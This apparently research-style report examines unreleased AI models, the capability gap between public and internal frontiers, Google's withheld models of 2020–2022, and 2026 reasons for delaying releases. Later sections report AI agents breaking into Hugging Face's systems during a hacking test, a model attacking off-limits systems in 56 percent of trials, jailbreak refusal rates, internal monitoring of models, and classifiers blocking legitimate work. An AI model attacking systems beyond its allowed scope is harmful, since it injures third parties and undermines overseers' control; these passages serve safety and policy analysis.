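# Unreleased AI models and the gap between the public and the true frontier

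## What an unreleased model is and how the gap is defined

An unreleased AI model is a trained model that only the company that built it and a few outside testers can use. Every commercial model starts out this way. Some stay unreleased for weeks, others for many months, and a few are never released. Meanwhile, the company's staff may be using the model to write software and run experiments. The *frontier*, the most capable AI in existence at a given moment, can therefore be ahead of the *public frontier*, the most capable AI that outsiders can use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected that the most advanced systems would exist first inside the companies developing them, and that some might be used only there.

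Most public comparisons of AI companies and countries use released models, because outsiders can test them. How inaccurate these comparisons are depends on what they leave out, which needs a careful definition.

### From training to release

A model consists of *weights*, a very large set of numbers learned in training. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, and its weights are adjusted to make it better at predicting what comes next. The American company Anthropic pre-trained its recent Claude models on text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but leaves it a poor assistant, so developers then post-train it. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as a programming problem,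 a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Heavy use of reinforcement learning produced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024.

What happens next varies from model to model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes one case. Early signs during training suggested that the model had very strong general abilities. Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own computer systems, and for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review (a check for harmful or uncontrolled behavior) before letting staff use a model widely. The first early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026. Further tests followed, some by outside groups, including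 government organizations. On April 7, six weeks after the first internal use, Anthropic announced the model and said that it would not make it generally available. Instead, it gave the model a *restricted release*, meaning access for chosen outside partners, by offering it to a number of organizations that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only.

A *general release* opens a model to any customer, through an app or a programming interface. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can change or withdraw the product. Some developers also publish the weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Anyone with enough hardware can run these *open-weight* models, and the developer has no practical way to recall them.

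A model exists in several versions during development. Anthropic saves "snapshots" at various points in training, and also keeps a "helpful only" version without any safeguards, which it used for some of its tests of dangerous capabilities. Unless the system card states otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on. The early version that staff received in February differed from the one that partners received in April, although both have the same name. This makes it hard to say how long a company "had" a model before releasing it, since the company spent some of that time finishing the model.

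### The dispute over "internal deployment"

Writers on AI governance agree that a developer's use of its own models matters, but disagree about what to call it. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that developed it, a definition they drew from the International AI Safety Report of 2025. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, keep the word "exclusively" and add that the system must be in working use, which excludes tools still under construction.

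Unreleased models are treated as a separate class because they tend to differ from the models customers use. Employees may work with helpful-only versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. The model may be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. Regulators learn about commercial products from outside signals such as user reports and press coverage, and internal use produces none of these.

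Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to counting a model as internally deployed only if it is used exclusively inside the company. They count any model the developer uses for *privileged tasks*, which materially shape the company's AI research, development or infrastructure, such as doing AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core systems. If a company lets a model rewrite parts of its training pipeline, an outsider would want to know how long the model works without supervision and who checks the result. Those questions matter just as much when the public can also buy access. Under the exclusive definition, though, the model stops counting as internally deployed on the day it goes on sale, even if its role inside the company hasn't changed.

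Charnock and colleagues prefer the term *unreleased models* for models that are available only, or almost only, to their developer. They acknowledge that these models carry their own dangers. Outsiders find it especially hard to judge what the most capable unreleased model can do, and therefore how much harm a thief could cause with its weights.

This disagreement depends partly on the difference between a model and a system. Stix and colleagues define a system as the weights plus their surroundings, such as prompts and databases. Kwon and Casper's first example of internal use is Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic sells to customers but that only its employees can use in a setup with access to private code. If that setup counts as a separate system, the exclusive definition covers more than its critics acknowledge. It still excludes an engineer's use of the ordinary public product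 on sensitive training code, and people could dispute how much reconfiguration makes a new system.

Charnock and colleagues propose a division that avoids both problems, and the terms below follow it, though more loosely in one respect. *Internal deployment* means a developer's use of a model for its own real work of any kind, whether or not the model is also released. *Unreleased model* means a trained model that nobody outside the developer can use, except a few testers. Claude Mythos Preview was both internally deployed and unreleased between February 24 and April 7. A model that staff keep using after its general release is internally deployed but no longer unreleased. A finished model that nobody uses is unreleased but not deployed.

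### Gaps in time, in capability and in access

A company's private models can be "ahead" of its public ones in several senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

This report usually measures the gap in time as the *release lag*, the weeks or months between a model's first regular use inside the company and its general release. Choosing a different starting point changes the result. For example, the database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a publication date of December 20, 2024, and a release date of April 16, 2025. The gap is almost four months if measured from the announcement, but it would be longer if measured from first internal use and OpenAI was already using o3 before announcing it. Two companies' lags are comparable only if both are measured from the same kind of event.

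The capability gap is the difference between what the best unreleased model and the best public model can do at a given moment. Measuring it requires a scale of ability, because the length of time a model is held back does not show how much better it is. A company might spend a year holding back a model that is hardly better than its rivals' products, or three weeks holding back one that is much better.

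The gap in access can exist even when both other gaps are zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on June 9, describes two products with identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguard classifiers, which are separate programs that detect requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. It gave vetted partners Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The public therefore got Anthropic's best model on the same day as its partners for most tasks, but roughly the previous model for cybersecurity. Permissions also create an access gap. A customer and an Anthropic engineer may use the same weights, but only the engineer can connect them to the company's training cluster.

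### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The capability gap is usually stated in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems, into one score. A single benchmark measures long-term progress poorly because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent, and at either end it can't distinguish between models of different ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposed combining many benchmarks. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new test is, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

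The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model *m* a capability C, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, related by

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score changes as capability moves away from that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain roughly 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A jump of 30 percentage points can therefore reflect a large or a modest advance, depending on the benchmark. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without release dates or computing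 power, and reports a 90 percent interval around each model's value.

The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory ten points represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon" computed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in about half of its attempts.

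The index has weaknesses that matter when the gaps are small. Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to well-known benchmarks, and a highly specialized model can score low despite being excellent in its own field. Estimates also change as new results come in. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in the data for Epoch's study of open-weight models in the first five months of 2026, and 154.6 in the September 1 data. At the recent pace of progress, that two-point revision equals nearly two months of progress.

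### Why a month is worth more when progress is faster

That pace has changed. Epoch AI fitted straight lines through the models that were the best available on their release, and found that the frontier of reasoning models has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. The earlier line, for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 onward, rose by 6 points a year. Under a steady trend the conversion is simple:

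capability gap in points = points gained per year × delay in years

OpenAI released GPT-4 about six months after training it. A delay that long put the public 3 points behind at the old pace and would put it 7 points behind at the new one, which is most of the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company that keeps the same release delay will therefore withhold more capability when research speeds up. A model 7 points better than anything public would have been 14 months ahead on the old trend and is six months ahead on the new one. Epoch dates models by release, so the 14 points a year describe the public frontier. If companies began holding models back for longer, the public trend would flatten for a while even though research inside the companies had not slowed.

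Epoch's comparison of open-weight models with the best closed ones shows that the conversion is less exact with real data. Both groups are public, but the same arithmetic applies to a hidden gap. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months in time and 8 points in capability (90 percent interval 7 to 11 points).

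At 14 points a year, though, 8 points should take about seven months. Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch decided when an open model had caught up. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resampled estimates, which makes the gap look shorter. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same capability gap can therefore be reported as four months or as more than eight, so a lead given in months means little unless readers know how it was calculated.

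Most unreleased models have no ECI value, because a model needs at least four usable benchmark scores to receive one and outsiders cannot test a model they cannot access. Epoch's data for the open-weight comparison include Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, labeled "unreleased" and without a score. Epoch acknowledges that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low because leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

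Anthropic has partly addressed this for its own models with an internal version of the index, called AECI. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, AECI uses Epoch's method with Anthropic's private benchmarks added, and it has appeared in the company's system cards since Mythos Preview. The company published the values only as a chart, so readers have had to estimate the numbers by eye or with software. A point of AECI is not interchangeable with a point of ECI because the underlying tests differ.

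## Google's withheld language and image models, 2020 to 2022

Between January 2020 and June 2022, Google publicly described five strong language and image models but let almost nobody outside the company use them. Outsiders can rarely check how good an unreleased model was, but in this early case they could eventually compare, because rivals released similar products and Google then hurried out its own. The popular story that Google had ChatGPT years early and chose not to ship it is partly true, but it overstates how far ahead Google was.

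### Meena and LaMDA

Meena was a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started it as a side project around 2018, and Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second test was needed because a bot that always answers "I don't know" makes sense most of the time. On average across the two tests, 79% of Meena's replies passed, compared with 86% for humans and about 56% for the best existing chatbot.

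Google announced Meena on January 28, 2020, without a public demo. The announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), gave unsolved safety and bias problems as the reason. It added that Google might make the trained model available to researchers in the coming months, but it never did.

Instead, the team built a larger successor called LaMDA. Noam Shazeer joined the project; he had helped invent the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models. The largest LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA at the company's developer conference in May 2021 with two prerecorded conversations, in which the model answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane.

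Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues followed with the technical paper, *LaMDA*, in January 2022. *LaMDA* described a system that drafted several replies, discarded those that a classifier judged unsafe, checked factual statements with tools such as a search system, and chose the best remaining reply. Training on crowd workers' ratings improved the model on every measure, but it still fell short of human level in safety and in backing its statements with sources. In a Google Research blog post also titled *LaMDA* (2022), the company called its work on a safety measure "very early".

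Members of the public first got access to a limited version in August 2022, through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google opened a fuller product, the chatbot Bard, in March 2023 with a waiting list.

### PaLM, Imagen and Parti

On April 4, 2022, Google announced PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. It beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard English-language tasks, according to *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022). When prompted to write out its reasoning, it also solved 58 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. The previous best, 55 percent, came from a version of GPT-3 that had been trained on 7,500 such problems and used a calculator and a separate answer-checking program. In the announcement, Google did not explicitly say why it was withholding PaLM. It wrote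 only that properly assessing possible harms would require analyzing each particular use. Google offered the model to selected developers in March 2023, and Bard was running on it by early April, when Fortune (2023) described the upgrade as recent.

Imagen, a diffusion model from May 2022, generated images from written descriptions. It started with random noise and removed it in steps until an image appeared. A language model with 4.6 billion parameters processed the description, a second model with 2 billion parameters generated a small image, and two smaller models enlarged it. Such systems are usually scored by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reported an FID of 7.27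 for Imagen and 10.39 for OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Human raters also preferred Imagen's images on a new set of 200 test prompts.

The same paper contains Google's fullest published explanation for withholding any of the five. People could use Imagen for harassment and misinformation. Some of its training data came from a collection of web images in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In the team's preliminary tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. For these reasons, the researchers released neither the code nor a public demo.

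Parti followed a month later. It had 20 billion parameters and used a different method, generating an image as a sequence of small pieces, much as a language model generates a sentence word by word. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) reported an FID of 7.23, nearly the same as Imagen's, in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*. Google also withheld Parti, saying it wanted further safeguards first, and never turned it into a product under that name.

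| Model | Developer | First shown | First outside access | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | None | Never |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | August 2022, limited version in AI Test Kitchen | March 2023, smaller version in Bard |
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | April 2022 | April 2022, small group of testers | September 2022, waiting list removed |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | March 2023, selected developers | By early April 2023, in Bard |
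| Imagen | Google | May 2022 | Late 2022, narrow demos in AI Test Kitchen | 2023, cloud customers |
| Parti | Google | June 2022 | None | Never |
| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI | August 2022 | August 2022 | August 2022, weights published |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | November 2022 | November 2022, free to use |

LaMDA reached Bard 22 months after its first public showing, and PaLM did so after about 12. These are not release lags as defined earlier, because Google did not publish when its staff began using the models. The real delays were longer, since Google had worked on Meena for years before publishing anything about it, and the Google Assistant team was already experimenting with LaMDA's answers while the public had no access.

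### The reasons people inside Google gave

Google's public explanations were mostly about safety, but employees described other worries too. The most detailed account is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which Fox Business carried online as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The Meena team had asked for at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer later pushed for a public demo of Meena's successor and failed again.

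According to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, the company considered releasing a version of the model at its May 2022 conference. He said Google dropped the plan when his belief began causing controversy internally. Google, which later fired him, said his concerns had no merit.

Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told Kantrowitz in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that the main obstacles to release were the fear of bad publicity and the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into praising Hitler. CNBC reported that shortly after ChatGPT's release, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company was moving more cautiously than a small startup because it faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers.

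Search had the most to lose, since search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company earned in 2022. A chatbot that invents facts undermines a search engine, and people who had used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that these sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Executives also worried that if a chatbot summarized the web in a paragraph, news sites and other publishers would lose visitors and blame Google.

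The evidence that cost held Google back is weaker, since outsiders raised the issue and none of the insiders in these accounts named it as a reason for refusing a release. When Google announced Meena, a researcher at the chatbot company Rasa told VentureBeat that a model of that size would probably need more than five seconds to answer on ordinary hardware. Google also launched Bard on what Pichai called a smaller and more efficient version of LaMDA (quoted in Detlaf, *Google's Sundar Pichai Talks Bard, LAMDA, and PaLM*). That suggests the full model was expensive to offer to millions of people, but not that Google withheld it in 2020 or 2021 because of the expense.

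Google's researchers seem to have meant what they said about safety. In November 2022, about four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, research vice president Zoubin Ghahramani told the Associated Press that it would be irresponsible for Google to let people mass-produce AI content without controls. But the company quickly became more willing to take risks once it had a competitor. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) recounts that by the end of January, Google had told one AI team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, according to a leaked memo. Google announced Bard on February 6, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA's safety scores had improved over the years, according to Google, but nothing suggests that they jumped that winter. Nemade believes that Google would have kept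 the technology to itself if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

De Freitas and Shazeer, LaMDA's best-known builders, left Google in late 2021. Pichai had personally asked them to stay but had not promised to release the chatbot. They founded Character.AI, which in 2022 began letting the public talk to chatbots that imitated historical and fictional characters. The LaMDA paper, published in January 2022, listed both men with a footnote that they had done the work while at Google.

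### Withheld access and published knowledge

Google did not let the public use its models, but it published much of the knowledge needed to build them. The LaMDA paper lists the dimensions of the network, the composition of the training data and the computing power used, which was 1,024 of Google's own chips for about 58 days. Google had long been open in this way. In the London Review of Books (2025), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie recalls with some astonishment that in 2004 the company published its solution to a central problem for any competitor, how to spread calculations over thousands of unreliable machines. Google also published the Transformer, on which OpenAI built its GPT models.

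Three months after Google published its paper on Meena, Facebook researchers presented their own chatbot in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) and compared it with Google's. They noted that Google had not released the model, its fixed set of test conversations, or the exact wording of the question put to the judges. Google employees had held the published conversations with Meena, and they knew which bot they were talking to. Another company could therefore learn how Google had built Meena but could not fully check how good it was.

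Departing employees also took knowledge with them. Former Google researchers founded or joined several startups working on large language models, including Character.AI, Cohere, Adept and Inflection AI. Google's refusal to release a model drove De Freitas and Shazeer to leave, so it may have spread the expertise behind that model faster.

Google's restraint did not keep the technology from the public for long. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights three months after Google announced Imagen. Concerns about an image collection had contributed to Google's decision not to release Imagen, and Stable Diffusion's training images came from a later, larger collection by the same organization.

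Within weeks, ChatGPT led Google both to open access to its models and to restrict publication of its research. In February 2023, Dean told staff to hold off sharing their work publicly, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Researchers could publish a finding only after Google had had a chance to use it in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. This change limits what the case can teach about later hidden models. In 2021 an attentive outsider could read about LaMDA long before using it, and so had a fair idea of where Google stood, but outsiders get no such warning when a company withholds both the model and the paper.

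### How large Google's lead was

Google showed LaMDA 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Meena 34 months before. Each gap measures a lead only if the Google model was about as good as ChatGPT. Kantrowitz writes that Google had an equal and perhaps better version working internally, but Nemade, the guest on that podcast, had stopped working on the chatbot in 2020, well before LaMDA reached its final form and two years before ChatGPT existed.

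Pichai gave a less flattering account in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe cofounder John Collison. He said Google had conceived essentially the same product as ChatGPT but had no version that had gone fully through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI had used this technique on ChatGPT. Pichai said the version of LaMDA he tried was "a lot more toxic" and that Google could not have released it at the time. A chief executive has an obvious interest in describing a missed opportunity this way, but the account fits the 2022 paper, in which LaMDA relied heavily on filtering out bad replies after the model had written them.

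A little outside testimony comes from several novelists whom Google invited to try a writing assistant built on LaMDA. One of them, Robin Sloan, found it of little use. Others liked it for research but found its sentences dull and clichéd. Sloan thought no better of ChatGPT as a literary assistant, so the testimony suggests that Google did not have a large lead, but not that LaMDA was worse.

Benchmarks also suggest a small lead. Meena was 1.7 times the size of GPT-2, but only four months later OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was larger than even LaMDA would be. PaLM was clearly stronger than GPT-3 in 2022, but GPT-3 was then two years old. On programming tasks, PaLM only matched Codex, a much smaller OpenAI code model from 2021, though PaLM was trained on far less code. Google's published comparisons also set its unreleased models against what OpenAI had made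 public. OpenAI had unreleased models too, and had finished training GPT-4 by the time ChatGPT came out. If Google was ahead of OpenAI's private work in general language ability in the spring of 2022, the lead probably lasted only months.

Google had hardly any lead in image generation. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 about six weeks before Google announced Imagen, and Saharia and colleagues call the two concurrent. Imagen scored better, but Saharia and colleagues acknowledge that FID, an image-quality metric, does not fully match how people judge quality. The practical difference was that OpenAI began letting outsiders use its model and Google did not.

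Bard was the first wide test of Google's language technology, and it went badly enough that Pichai acknowledged the muted reception and stressed that the release was an experiment. Bard started on a reduced version of LaMDA, so it was an imperfect test of the withheld models. Its early demonstrations contained factual errors, as did those of Microsoft's new chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology. The move to PaLM gave Bard a much larger model, but in early April the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, still found it easy to trick into producing misinformation. Bard's first months support a Google spokesman's earlier statement to the Journal that there is a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day. Despite years of research, Google still had to do much of the work of making a good chatbot after its competitor had launched one.

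Pichai conceded on *Cheeky Pint* that Google had fallen behind in frontier language models, and thought outsiders recognized its recovery only with the release of Gemini 2.5 in 2025. By May 2026, Google was reporting 900 million regular users of its Gemini chatbot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). The researchers, chips and data centers behind the withheld models helped Google catch up, but it had no finished equivalent of ChatGPT in 2021.

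## Why developers hold models back, and why they release them

Google kept LaMDA private mostly because of concerns about safety and its reputation, and changed course once it had to compete with ChatGPT. Developers still face both pressures, and both are now stronger. Some models can break into well-protected computers, and some noticeably speed up AI research, which are better reasons to keep a model private than the fear of an embarrassing answer. Withholding a model also means giving up more revenue than it did in 2021, because selling access to models now brings in billions of dollars a month.

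### Dangerous capabilities and unfinished safeguards

OpenAI explained its delay of GPT-6 Astra in unusual detail. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what protections a model needs, sets thresholds for cybersecurity ability. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", the threshold below. OpenAI expanded its safeguard testing and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

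OpenAI already had another reason for caution. Its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI still paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on August 28.

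By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as its browser opened a single file. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards were left to catch the remaining attempts. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards went after off-limits systems in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), but planned to limit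 the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a group of testers at first.

Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Mythos Preview in April. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the model could find tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic would not release it publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous of these abilities. Two months later it released Fable 5 with classifiers that were stricter than it ultimately wanted. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that they would also catch some legitimate scientific and security work. A developer can therefore release a model sooner if it is willing to block more harmless requests.

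Delaying a release protects the public from malicious customers but does much less about a model that misbehaves while the company's own staff are using it, so OpenAI restricted its internal work as well. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Internal precautions are also expensive, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring Astra-class models adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. *Beware delaying public deployment* objects that a delay can itself do harm by widening the gap between public and internal models.

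### Serving costs, copying and private advantage

Besides danger, Anthropic gave expense as a reason for holding Mythos back. In March 2026, a data leak exposed a draft announcement in which the company called the model expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic wrote in the draft that it was working to make the model "much more efficient" before releasing it, according to The Decoder. When Fable 5 arrived in June, it cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. A high price can cover the expense of running a large model, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips, and chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research.

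Releasing a model also lets competitors use *distillation*, which means training their own model on its outputs to copy some of its ability cheaply. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to withhold their largest models partly for this reason. The evidence for this motive is weaker than for safety or cost because it comes from researchers' expectations, not from a company's account of a particular delay.

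The advantage of exclusive use is easier to document. Two days after Astra's release, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, wrote that the model had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. His team's productivity rose so much that it moved some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post as an example of how leading companies benefit from using their models first. Sottiaux did not say that OpenAI delayed Astra to preserve this advantage, and the company's published explanation concerns security. But a delay for safety reasons also gives the developer this advantage, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive is behind it.

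In August 2025, a year before Astra, Delaney and Acharya predicted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that this incentive would grow, because a company has little reason to give its competitors a tool that speeds up their research.

Some models stay private because the developer never planned to sell them. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. One of these is Model 2, which its staff use heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

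### Rules that delay release in some countries

Some models are available in the United States but not elsewhere. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organization GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 percent were released later in the European Union than in the United States, or never released there. The figure for the United Kingdom was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

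GovAI tentatively identifies regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, or 82 percent. Nine others seem to have had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main legal obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. The EU and UK have similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to clarify how the rules apply to language models.

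The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. However, the act's provisions on general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after the period covered by the study's data. The study therefore provides little evidence about what the act will do once companies risk penalties.

These delays barely affect the gap between the public frontier and the true one, because Americans could already use the models. They also rarely kept Europeans from the best model available, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK never had to wait for the top model, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus app. European developers could still use that model through its programming interface from the first day.

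Such delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. By then, American security policy may have been the bigger obstacle to European access. Developers were offering several models only to selected organizations, and US export controls later led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos, and also Fable, which was already on general sale.

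### Revenue, rivals and investors

A company can withhold its best model and still grow in the short term. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $30 billion in April 2026, while it was limiting Mythos to about 40 organizations. Customers were evidently still willing to pay for its older models.

A developer's sales are less secure when competitors release better models. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a slowdown and attributes it partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of Astra. A better internal model does not help Anthropic's sales until customers can buy some version of it.

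Anthropic also needs the income. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year, so it could afford a delay of some months, but it could not meet those commitments for long without selling strong models.

Competition can lead developers to loosen a model's restrictions as well as release it sooner. In September 2026, as OpenAI was limiting access to Astra, Anthropic said its new models would interrupt 85 percent fewer medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) presents this as a commercially friendly move before Anthropic's stock-market listing. The change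 may also have been planned already, since Anthropic had said in June that it expected to reduce unnecessary interventions as testing continued after launch.

Developers want feedback from users because testers inside a company can look for dangerous answers but can't easily anticipate every legitimate question from a nurse or a security engineer. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work, and planned to adjust them after release.

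Competitors also limit what one company's restraint can achieve. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a dispute in which the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused some uses on safety grounds. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The dispute was over terms of use, not release timing, but an executive deciding whether to delay a product also worries that a competitor will take the customers and the danger will remain.

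Investors add to this pressure. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. Investors also worry that AI companies will be worth less if officials can delay their most valuable products, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

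Anthropic's structure gives its managers some protection from investor pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors, and the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. Outside investors therefore can't simply vote for a faster release, but they can sell their shares or refuse to finance new data centers.

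Recruitment probably matters less. Google lost De Freitas and Shazeer after refusing to release their chatbot, and Delaney and Acharya warn that strict security could deter talented people used to Silicon Valley's open culture. But a company that keeps its best model private can also offer recruits the chance to use it, which they can't get elsewhere.

### What AI researchers expect

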